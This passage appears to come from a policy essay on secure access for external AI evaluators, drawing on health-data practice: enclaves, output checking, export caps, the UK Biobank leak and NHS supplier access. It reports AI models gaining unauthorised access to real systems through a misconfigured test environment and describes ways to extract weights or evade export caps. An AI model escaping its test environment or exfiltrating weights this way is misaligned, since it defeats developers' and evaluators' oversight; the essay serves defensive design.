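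The developer can also bring evaluators into a supervised room. Volkov and colleagues base this idea on the secure facilities where intelligence and nuclear staff read secret material. Visitors hand over their phones, guards watch the door, and the walls block sound and radio signals. Inside, an auditor could have full access to the model. A cheaper variant is a locked-down laptop with no USB or printer connection that can only connect to the developer's system. The essay's guesses at how much a secure room would slow auditors down range from 20% to a factor of ten.

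In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside assessors, so on-site evaluation is evidently feasible for a few people at a time.

A locked-down screen protects model weights better than it protects patient records. An analyst can remember a neighbour's diagnosis after seeing it on screen, but nobody can memorise or photograph the two terabytes that a trillion-parameter model takes up when stored at two bytes per parameter. However, the developer's smaller secrets, such as an unusual design or training method, are as easy to remember as a diagnosis.

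### Evaluators have secrets too

When an evaluator works through an ordinary interface or in a room at the developer, the developer can usually see everything the evaluator does. Health bodies can generally watch researchers in the same way, and most researchers have little reason to mind. An evaluator has more reason to mind, because a test is much less useful once the developer has seen the questions.

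Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the mutual privacy problem formally. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs some information the other wants to withhold. For instance, the evaluator may need to run the weights, while the owner needs to know what the evaluator's code will do to them.

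Evaluators mainly want to keep their test questions out of the training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Fear of leaks also affects which tests evaluators are willing to run. Bucknall and colleagues say it was why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, not the fully private one.

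The questions may also be dangerous in themselves. A government test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain facts that the government doesn't want to share with anyone, including an AI company. Evaluators may want to hide their scoring methods as well, because developers who know exactly how a test is scored can tailor a model to it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that if audit questions stayed secret, auditors could treat them as intellectual property and make a business of auditing.

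Medicine also has this problem when a company wants to test its AI on a hospital's scans, because the company needs to protect its model and the hospital needs to protect its patients' data. MedPerf, a platform run by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests medical models on data that never leave the hospital. It has also evaluated encrypted imaging models in the kind of hardware enclave that AI evaluators are now trying.

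### How a hardware enclave works

A hardware enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who removed the memory from the machine could not read the data.

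Encryption does not help if the program inside the enclave sends the secrets out. Both parties therefore need to know what the program is, and attestation lets them check. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and a random number that the party has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The party compares the hashes with the ones it expects, which it can get by building the same software from public source code or asking someone it trusts to do so. It sends its data only if everything matches.

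The nonprofit OpenMined has built an open-source library, PySyft, for running evaluations this way. An evaluation has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the test questions and the code for the evaluation.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
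3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can give the other a mock version of its model or questions to work with.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secret material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out sensitive passages, provided that a software tool confirms that those passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
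7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

### The pilots

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a small-scale test. The test used GPT-2, an old public model with 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version, instead of a confidential Anthropic model. Five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

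The design hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, though neither side had real secrets to protect. Anthropic could still read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which would be a serious disclosure with a frontier model.

With everyone on a call, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. (Beers and Toner give a looser figure for the run, "under two hours".) The test put just five questions to a small model, so its run time is almost no guide to how long a real evaluation would take to run. The other 27 minutes are a better guide, because a larger test would have more code, which people would still have to read and approve.

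The first pilots with real secrets came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind was letting outsiders test a Gemini Flash-Lite model in an enclave. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

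OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses to its own questions, and its staff judged them. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no safety scores because the purpose was to test whether the method worked.

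It worked, but with some compromises, which the technical report describes. Running Gemini using only open-source components would have taken Google's engineers a great deal of extra work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the agreed list. Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

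The model was small enough to run on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest frontier models need many chips, and the team next wants to build encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Speed may be less of a problem, since both OpenMined accounts put the loss from running in a GPU enclave at under 5%. However, the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) points to higher hardware costs and a penalty for encrypting data sent to the GPU.

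Governments are interested in the method. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that must keep models, data or test questions confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

### Who has to be trusted

Patients whose records are held in a secure data environment have to trust the health body that runs the computers and approves the users. With an enclave, developers and evaluators need to trust each other less, but both have to trust the chip maker. If the secrets inside the chip leak, or the chip maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the signatures prove nothing. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Researchers have found several ways to break into earlier enclaves, and the chip makers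 have had to repair them.

Trask and colleagues argue that the secrets are safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That is fairly reassuring when the cloud provider is a third party, as Microsoft was in 2024. But in the Gemini pilots, the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from, and Google's services also provided the enclave's attestation. There is no sign that Google misused this position, and AVERI was still better protected than if it had sent its questions through an ordinary interface. But an evaluator with serious doubts about a developer would want a different company to host the enclave and someone independent to check the attestation.

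The parties also depend on whoever reviews the code. A hash can confirm that the enclave is running the program they approved, but it can't show whether the reviewer missed a line that leaks the questions. A small evaluator may have no one who can review a developer's code and would have to borrow or hire an expert. Open code helps because a single honest outsider can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

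Attestation also doesn't prove that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. A developer could submit a well-behaved version for testing and sell another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave sign the test results and the parties record them in a public register, so that users can check whether they are dealing with the audited model. This would only work if the developer also ran its public service in a way that users could verify, which is a much bigger commitment than lending a model briefly for testing.

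### Fixed tests and open-ended work

Enclaves suit fixed tests, where the evaluator has a list of questions and a scoring method. Both sides approve the code once, and the developer learns nothing it could use to prepare for the next round. Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge fit this pattern well and also have the strongest reason to be kept secret.

Exploratory work is difficult when both sides must approve each experiment. An evaluator looking for signs of deception inside a model might write a probe, look at the result and rewrite the probe a dozen times in a morning. If each version needed approval and each approval took as long as the one in 2024, a dozen approvals would take more than five hours. The evaluator would also have to show the developer which ideas they were pursuing to get the next experiment approved.

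The approval step also gives the developer a veto. In OpenMined's earlier work with the video platform Dailymotion, researchers wanted to know whether the platform's algorithms promoted sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion approved it and ran it on the real data. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion. But Dailymotion could have refused. A technical safeguard can remove a company's best excuse for refusing access, but it can't make the company agree. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments the model's owner had the right to reject any research question, and they suggest legislation to compel access for important research.

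As a compromise, the two sides could approve a set of tools once, rather than each question. The developer would review a program that let the evaluator send any prompt, read activations and train probes, but limited how much data could leave. The evaluator could then work freely within it, much as the epidemiologist does. Such a program would be harder to secure than a fixed test, because its flexibility would give a dishonest user more ways to extract information. For the most open-ended work, a supervised room is probably still the better choice, and evaluators would have to accept that the developer might learn what they were looking for.

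### A model can act

A secure data environment only has to control people, because patient records do nothing unless someone uses them. A model under test, however, can write and run code and look for ways out of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company had reported that July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This happened because a misconfigured third-party test environment had left internet access open. Test environments therefore have to control the model as well as the evaluator, and evaluators have to take on some of the security work that in health falls mainly to the data holder.

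The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion after an incident of its own, in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

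Monitoring is hard to combine with a double-blind enclave, which hides the prompts and responses from the developer, so its security staff can't notice if the model starts attacking something. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave could help, because a model that tampered with its own weights or surroundings would change the hash and stop the test. But the attestation they describe records the software as it loads, so catching a change made during a test would require repeated checks. A hash also wouldn't reveal a model that left the software alone and used an open internet connection. It would be safer to block all outside connections and include, in the code that both sides approve, a monitor that can stop the test and raise an alarm without revealing the questions.

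## Checking what leaves the secure environment

Researchers using a secure workspace have to take some files out to publish their findings. An epidemiologist needs a table for a journal article, and an evaluator needs scores, charts and examples of what a model did. Output checking means inspecting these files before they leave, at a checkpoint often called an airlock.

### What a checker looks for

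A checker first looks for raw data, such as a file with one row per patient or a chart with one dot per patient. Researchers sometimes include raw data by accident, for instance when a code file still contains a few real records that someone pasted in for testing.

The risk from small counts is harder to spot. Suppose a table shows a year's hospital admissions in a small town by age, sex and diagnosis, and the only woman over 85 is listed under "alcoholic liver disease". Anyone who knows that a neighbour of that age was in hospital that year can learn her diagnosis from the table, even though it contains no names.

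Deleting the 1 may not be enough. If the row total is 20 and the other cells are 12 and 7, a reader can recover the missing number by subtraction. UK Biobank (2026), a large health research charity, reprints advice on this problem in its Oversight Committee's report. Researchers can leave suppressed cells out of the totals, or round every count to a base of at least five and add up the rounded figures. They can also merge categories or cover a longer period or a larger area.

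Two tables that are harmless separately can reveal a patient's information when compared. If a checker approves a table on 200 patients in March and the same table on 199 in April, after one has withdrawn, the difference describes that one patient. A checker therefore needs to know what has already left the environment. Large counts can also reveal personal information. If all 30 men in a group have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a man is in the group also knows his diagnosis.

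Most of this does not apply to an evaluator's scores, because a result like "the model solved 14 of 50 tasks" reveals nothing about a person. Someone checking files that leave an AI developer's workspace would instead look for pieces of the weights, details of the model's design, dangerous instructions the model had written, and personal information from its training data.

### Trained models as outputs

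A trained model is a difficult output because a checker cannot read it. A table has perhaps a hundred labelled numbers, but a model may have millions of unlabelled ones, some of which may encode individual records. A "nearest neighbour" model, for example, predicts by looking up the most similar past cases, so the model file contains those cases. A neural network doesn't store records in this way, but it can memorise some of them, particularly unusual ones, and reproduce them when given the right prompt. UK Biobank's committee sees "a reasonable prospect" of this with models trained on its participants' data. This risk is also why Foresight has stayed inside NHS England's environment.

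In 2022, the publicly funded GRAIMATTER project published recommendations for UK secure environments on releasing trained models. It warned that the environments lacked mature controls for this, and it developed attacks that can be run on a model before release to test what information it leaks. One such attack compares the model's confidence on records it was trained on with its confidence on similar records it has never seen. If the model is much more confident on the first group, an outsider could use the difference to work out who was in the dataset. This would reveal a person's diagnosis if, for example, everyone in the dataset has HIV. A model that withstands the known attacks may still be vulnerable to a new one, and a checker cannot recall the model after release.

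A researcher can also train the model with differential privacy, which adds noise to guarantee mathematically that no single record can change the result by much. This usually makes the model less accurate. Alternatively, the model can stay inside the secure environment while outsiders send it questions. This protects the model file, but someone still has to check the answers.

Evaluators of frontier models also produce trained models. If they fine-tune the developer's model, the result is still almost entirely the developer's weights, so it has to stay in the secure environment. But a developer could let evaluators take out a simple probe with little risk to the weights, because a probe that reads 10,000 activations needs only about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes at two bytes each.

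### UK Biobank

UK Biobank shows what can happen when an otherwise careful data holder does not check outputs. It holds health records, measurements and samples from 500,000 volunteers it recruited between 2006 and 2010.

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data. Their institutions signed contracts to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it at the end of a three-year project. UK Biobank describes its system in terms of the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it lists only its review of researchers' publications. By the time a paper came out, the data had been on computers outside UK Biobank for months or years.

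In 2021 the charity opened a cloud platform to researchers, partly because whole genome sequences were too large to send out. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for almost all work and marked its own data files so that nobody could download them. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results. No technical control checked whether a results file was really a slightly altered table of participants. Exporting such a table broke the rules, and users had to take training. The company running the platform monitored it for unusual downloads but could raise an alert only afterwards.

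Participants' data had already leaked through the code-sharing site GitHub. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded the data along with it. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, and that one exposed file had hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. In March 2026 UK Biobank confirmed that such exposures had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). A Guardian reporter picked out one volunteer's diagnoses using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. UK Biobank replies that this volunteer had cooperated, and that it knows of nobody who has been identified without such help. This is only partly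 reassuring, because many friends and colleagues already know those two facts about a person.

medConfidential had also noticed the missing check. In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as a supposed trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba where people sell to each other. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar resources. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three seemed to offer participants' data. One of these advertised records on all 500,000 participants, though the seller showed UK Biobank only screenshots of a small part.

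The technology minister told Parliament that the data could include age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measures from biological samples (Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026)). Month and year of birth was half of the information the Guardian's reporter had needed. The committee found only tables on sale, although The Next Web wrote that genomes were on sale too. Nobody has ever been able to download the whole genome sequences.

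The investigation traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher said that someone not registered on the project had got in through a colleague's account. In the third, a screenshot pointed to one project and the dataset to another, and UK Biobank has no clear explanation. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered the tables on the platform and then exported them. This account relies heavily on what the hospitals said, most of which UK Biobank cannot verify. Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The committee's independent risk expert thought that UK Biobank might never have known without the tip-off.

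UK Biobank suspended all access on 23 April. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that the platform would return with a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of all exports. An automated checking system would follow around the end of the year. Researchers were told to expect the platform back in early May.

In June, the Oversight Committee set the stricter condition that the platform stay closed until it had an output check, probably a manual one at first. UK Biobank had already been planning an automated check, because checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had also agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 that GP records would not be available on the platform until such checks were in place. All three therefore knew about the gap, but the agreement covered only the new GP data, not the existing records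 of half a million people.

The reopening has been slow. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased return from September, with no downloads at first, limited manual checking later in the year and automated checking by early 2027. But under the committee's schedule, the software that makes the automated decisions is due to be finished between April and June 2027. The platform was still closed at the end of September. On 22 October, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins said that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening. UK Biobank had not announced a working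 airlock by early December.

An airlock cannot recover data that have already left. In its June report, UK Biobank counted about 700 institutions that had not confirmed deleting their copies after their contracts ended. In April, about 1,200 projects still held downloaded data, most of them presumably legitimately, since their contracts had not yet ended. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

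### What a size cap protects

Collins did not say how large an exported file could be under the April plan. The limit matters because removing $S$ bytes under a cap of $C$ bytes a day takes $S/C$ days. A size cap suits model weights much better than patient records, as the illustrative figures below show for a cap of 100 megabytes (MB) a day.

| What someone wants to take | Size | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
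| Weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 10,000 |
| Weights of a model with 10 billion parameters, at one byte each | 10 gigabytes | 100 |
| Table of 500,000 people with 100 two-byte fields | 100 MB | 1 |
| 10,000 users' conversations of 5,000 characters each | 50 MB | 0.5 |
| 1,000 test questions of 1,000 characters each | 1 MB | 0.01 |

The large model would take 27 years to leak, while the table of half a million people would leak in a day. The conversations, which represent a sample of training data, and an evaluator's secret questions would leak even faster. The gap is likely to widen, because frontier models are growing while a medical record or a test question stays about the same size. *Double Blind Evals*, the 2026 technical report on the Gemini pilots, reports that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

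A lower cap would not solve the problem for health data, because legitimate results can be larger than stolen records. Suppose a genetic study reports a result for each of ten million variants, at 50 bytes per variant. The file is 500 MB, five times the size of the table containing everyone's records. A cap low enough to block the stolen table would also block the study's results, so someone has to check the file's contents.

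### Getting around a cap

Even for weights, the estimate of 10,000 days applies only to one person using one account to copy the file unchanged. With ten accounts used together, it would take 1,000 days, and with a hundred, 100. The cap should therefore apply to the combined total for everyone with access to a given model, not to each user. The Xianyu sellers who borrowed colleagues' logins show that a holder can't assume that one account means one person.

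A thief can also compress the data to get it out faster. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the time to 5,000 days, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief who already has a closely related model needs only the differences between the two, which could be much smaller. Records can shrink even more than models. If the 100 fields in the table are all yes-or-no answers, each needs one bit instead of sixteen, which reduces the table to about 6 MB.

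Someone can copy some of a model's ability without exporting its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The size of the weights therefore offers no protection against this kind of imitation. A daily allowance of 100 MB holds roughly 17 million English words, so a few weeks of exports would make a large training set. The imitation will usually be weaker than the original, but it may be good enough to sell or to do harm. Imitation is easier if the evaluator can also export the probability of every possible next word, because each answer then carries much more information. No export cap that left room for ordinary testing would prevent this, so a developer has to rely on the purpose clause and on noticing queries that look more like harvesting than testing.

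### The glass-box design

A cap works best for an evaluator who needs to study a lot inside the workspace but take very little out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, proposes such an arrangement, called "de facto glass-box" evaluation. It resembles the "de facto white-box" access that Tlaie and Farrell described a year earlier, except that the model runs in a hardware enclave with attestation.

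Evaluators work through what the paper calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which gives them signals for analysis but never the raw parameters. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has a similar design, and McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list what evaluators can do with it. They can record activations and change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts. They can also calculate gradients with respect to the input and, in models made of many specialised parts, see which parts handle a given prompt.

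The interface alone would not keep the weights secret. Suppose one step in the model multiplies a list of 10,000 numbers, $x$, by a matrix $W$ with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, giving $y = Wx$. An evaluator who records $x$ and $y$ for 10,000 suitably different prompts can solve for every number in $W$, even if the interface never shows a parameter. But $W$ has 100 million entries, which at one byte each would use up a 100 MB daily export allowance, and a trillion-parameter model has the equivalent of 10,000 such matrices. An evaluator who worked out the weights inside the workspace could therefore take out only a small fraction of them.

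That is the job of the second part of the design, a governed exit pipeline, which every result must pass through. The ICML paper sets out a formal threat model and says the pipeline bounds the risk of extraction. The simplest bound of this type comes from counting. A message of $n$ bits can distinguish between at most $2^n$ possibilities, so it cannot carry more than $n$ bits of information about the weights, however ingenious the sender. If $k$ accounts can each export $C$ bits a day for $T$ days, the total leak $L$ satisfies

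$$L \le k \times C \times T.$$

Five evaluators, each allowed to export 100 MB a day, could remove at most 10 GB over the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice, or 1% of the trillion-parameter model in the table.

The bound holds only if the total includes every way information can leave. An evaluator's screen is one, since a person can photograph it or copy down what it shows. Response time is another, because a program could signal a 0 with a quick reply and a 1 with a slow one. The enclave also has to withstand attack, and the developer has to know how many accounts there really are. The formula also doesn't account for what the evaluator already knew. If the model is a lightly modified version of a public one, 10 gigabytes might cover most of the difference.

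A limit on quantity can also let valuable information out, because that information may be very short. The number of layers in a model fits in a single byte, and a developer's best training trick might fit in a paragraph. The pipeline therefore needs rules about the kind of output as well as its size. It might pass scores and small probes automatically, limit how much of the model's text an evaluator can quote, and send anything else to a human reviewer.

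The ICML paper judges the enclaves ready for practical use, but says that someone still has to implement and test the instrumentation. Pour Demain has started by using an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute to read activations inside an enclave. With GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters on eight chips, the enclave slowed this work by about 33%, compared with about 7% when the same model ran normally. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave platform, attribute most of the extra delay to the tool, which has to turn off a shortcut that lets the chip replay a recorded sequence of steps. The processor then has to send each instruction separately over an encrypted link. They think a better design could recover some of the speed. Even at 33%, the delay matters little for most safety research.

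### Who runs the exit

In health, the data holder normally checks the outputs, and this seldom causes conflict because the checker is protecting patients. An AI developer that checks an evaluator's outputs reads findings about its own product before anyone else does. It could delay the release of an awkward chart by calling it a security risk, and the evaluator would struggle to disprove this without showing someone the chart. The ICML paper partly allows for this by offering three setups that divide trust differently between the parties.

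The developer has a legitimate interest in what leaves the environment, since the secrets are its own. Both sides could reasonably agree on rules for file size and type in advance, have software apply them, and have someone who works for neither side decide doubtful cases within a day or two. The developer could see a log of file sizes and types immediately, and the contents when the evaluator was ready to share them.

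Manual checking would be much more practical for an AI developer than for UK Biobank. The charity has more than 28,000 researchers on its mailing list, so it needs either 80 checkers or a machine. A developer usually has a handful of evaluators at a time, so one or two trained people could read everything they wanted to take out. The more likely difficulty is finding checkers who know enough about frontier models to recognise a secret but don't already work for a developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and the auditing now in place. For checking what leaves the secure environment, much of that gap could be closed without new technology.

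## Vetting people and limiting their privileges

Health bodies also vet the people who get accounts and limit what each account can do, because checking files in an airlock doesn't show whether the person exporting them is the one the data holder approved. At UK Biobank, unregistered people apparently reached the data through borrowed logins.

### Researchers and engineers

The health body normally accredits researchers before they enter a secure data environment, checking their training and their qualifications or experience. A contract with their university or company lets the health body hold the institution to account as well as the researcher. Each researcher then gets a role with permissions that match the project. An analyst might be able to read three tables but not add users or change settings. The account expires when the project ends.

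A supplier's engineer is given access to keep the system running, and doesn't have to justify a research question as a researcher does. An administrator who repairs faults and sets other people's permissions may be able to open every table, including ones with names and addresses that no researcher sees. Such broad access makes engineers' accounts the most useful ones to steal, even though most engineers have no interest in the records.

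### The National Data Integration Tenant

In 2026 NHS England had to apologise for misdescribing its suppliers' access to patient records in the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), part of the Federated Data Platform that Palantir runs. Hospitals send records to the NDIT, where NHS England checks them, removes identifiers and otherwise prepares them for analysts elsewhere. According to NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), it manages over 400 national data collections and wants the NDIT to replace more than 25 separate ways of gathering them. By mid-2026 the NDIT held only a few of these collections, such as cancer waiting times. Removing names can't protect patients at this stage, because staff need the names to match records to the right person, so protection depends largely on who has access to the NDIT.

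Originally, anyone who worked with identifiable records in the NDIT had to apply for access to each dataset. The DPIA, from July 2025, also required a manager to confirm that the person's job needed access. The person had to show a criminal record check, take a course on patients' opt-outs and work in the UK. Permissions depended on purpose as well as role, so an engineer working on one dataset could not open another team's workspace. According to the DPIA, only NHS England staff would have access to identifiable records.

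In May 2026 the Financial Times' *NHS to grant Palantir contractors ‘unlimited access’ to patient data* reported on an internal briefing note from April about a new administrator role. The role gave people from outside NHS England, including Palantir's engineers, "unlimited access" to the NDIT. External workers had asked for it because applying for one dataset at a time was "too inconvenient". The official who wrote the note warned that the public might lose confidence, and that wider access would make it harder to know who was looking at what. The official recommended capping the number of external administrators, limiting their time and reviewing their access regularly. Officials told the newspaper that they had accepted the recommendation and that only a small number of people would get the role.

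Digital Health News' *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026) reported that Louis Mosley of Palantir UK objected that "unlimited" described a technical permission inside one staging environment, not access to all NHS patient data. His correction is fair, but the records in that environment still include patients' names.

On 15 May, NHS England told an advisory group that the published DPIA had described suppliers' access incorrectly, according to the minutes of the *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*. The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, said in a statement on 3 June that her office had reviewed the DPIA alongside the ICO and had not known that contractors could see identifiable records. Later that month, a health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, apologised to MPs. She called the problem a documentation error that had not affected the platform's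 safeguards, according to Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026).

NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* admitted the error, promised to correct the DPIA and apologised "for any confusion". It also defended the access. Three Palantir engineers had administrator rights to support the platform around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access for particular tasks. All of them needed government security clearance and worked under NHS England's instructions. NHS England rechecked the external administrators' access every three months, audited the logs every month and said that engineers did not routinely look at patient data.

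In a 28 July update to her statement, the National Data Guardian (2026) noted the apology but said that, as an outsider to the platform, she could not verify NHS England's claim that the access was technically necessary. She also cited the "no surprises" principle of NHS confidentiality, under which patients should not be surprised by who can see their records.

The access may well be necessary, because a national platform can need fixing at any hour and three administrators is not many. But the minister's "documentation error" understates the problem. If external workers found it inconvenient to apply for each dataset, some of them presumably had access to identifiable records before the new role existed. Besides the DPIA, a privacy notice was also misleading. In January 2026, NHS England told patients in its *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product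 privacy notice* that Palantir processed de-identified data. Yet the processing instructions that NHS England (2025) had issued to Palantir, and attached to the DPIA, listed names, addresses and diagnoses. A reviewer who compared the notice with the instructions could have asked which Palantir staff saw those details.

Sam Smith of medConfidential, quoted in The Next Web's *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (2026), denied that this was "little more than a typo" and blamed a culture in which staff fear telling leaders the truth. The error was repeated, which supports his view that it was more than a typo. His claim about the culture is harder to judge, since at least one official had put the risks in writing in April.

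Palantir told the Financial Times that its software made misuse "technically impossible" because of detailed controls that the NHS oversees. This claim is less convincing for administrators, whose job includes managing the platform's settings. Palantir also managed the encryption keys, according to NHS England's *System Level Security Policy (SLSP)* (2026). In practice, NHS England relies on clearance, contracts and its monthly audit to deter misuse. Saif Abed, a security adviser quoted in Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026), was more worried about theft. He warned that one compromised administrator account could cause an enormous breach.

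### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to match privileges to risks in a framework for access to frontier models, which they published for RUSI in May 2026. They ran three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers, evaluators, governments and cybersecurity firms. Google, a company that decides on evaluators' access, helped fund this study of how risky that access is. Hurel and colleagues nonetheless argue against blanket restrictions and cite a warning that overly strict policies could stifle critical research.

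The framework has seven categories of risk, plus "weaponisation", which can result from the others. Its matrix rates each one for eight kinds of access. The table below shows the ratings for querying the model and for "write" access, which means changing the model's internals.

| Risk | What happens | Querying | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or training an imitation | Medium | Medium |
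| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safety controls | High | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Low | Medium |
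| Credential compromise | Someone steals an approved person's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | High |

An evaluator who can only send queries can't change the model, so manipulation doesn't apply. They could collect its answers to train an imitation, which is why theft is rated medium. Jailbreaks are rated high because "high" means that the access is a main mechanism for the attack, and jailbreaks are carried out through queries. The rating doesn't measure how much an evaluator adds to the risk from the public. For a released model with its usual safeguards, the added risk is probably very small, since any paying customer can try a jailbreak.

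Write access is different because its effects last. A jailbreak ends with the session, but someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its safety training or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses that copy. Evaluators still need to fine-tune models to see whether suppressed behaviour returns. The developer can give them a separate copy in a sealed workspace and delete it afterwards. No customer would use that copy, which removes most of the manipulation risk, but the risk of weaponisation remains for as long as a version without safeguards exists.

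The authors call their ratings indicative, and they have little evidence for them. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. Their example of access persistence is a folder that one of Anthropic's contractors left open to the public, which they acknowledge was a misconfiguration. The matrix is a useful checklist of what could go wrong with a given permission, but a "high" in one cell is too weakly supported to justify refusing access.

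### Stolen logins and old accounts

Hurel and colleagues treat credential compromise and access persistence as risks that make all the others worse at every level of access. A thief with an evaluator's login can do whatever the evaluator can. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen digital tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to take large volumes of data. Software uses these tokens in place of passwords, so a thief who has one may not have to log in.

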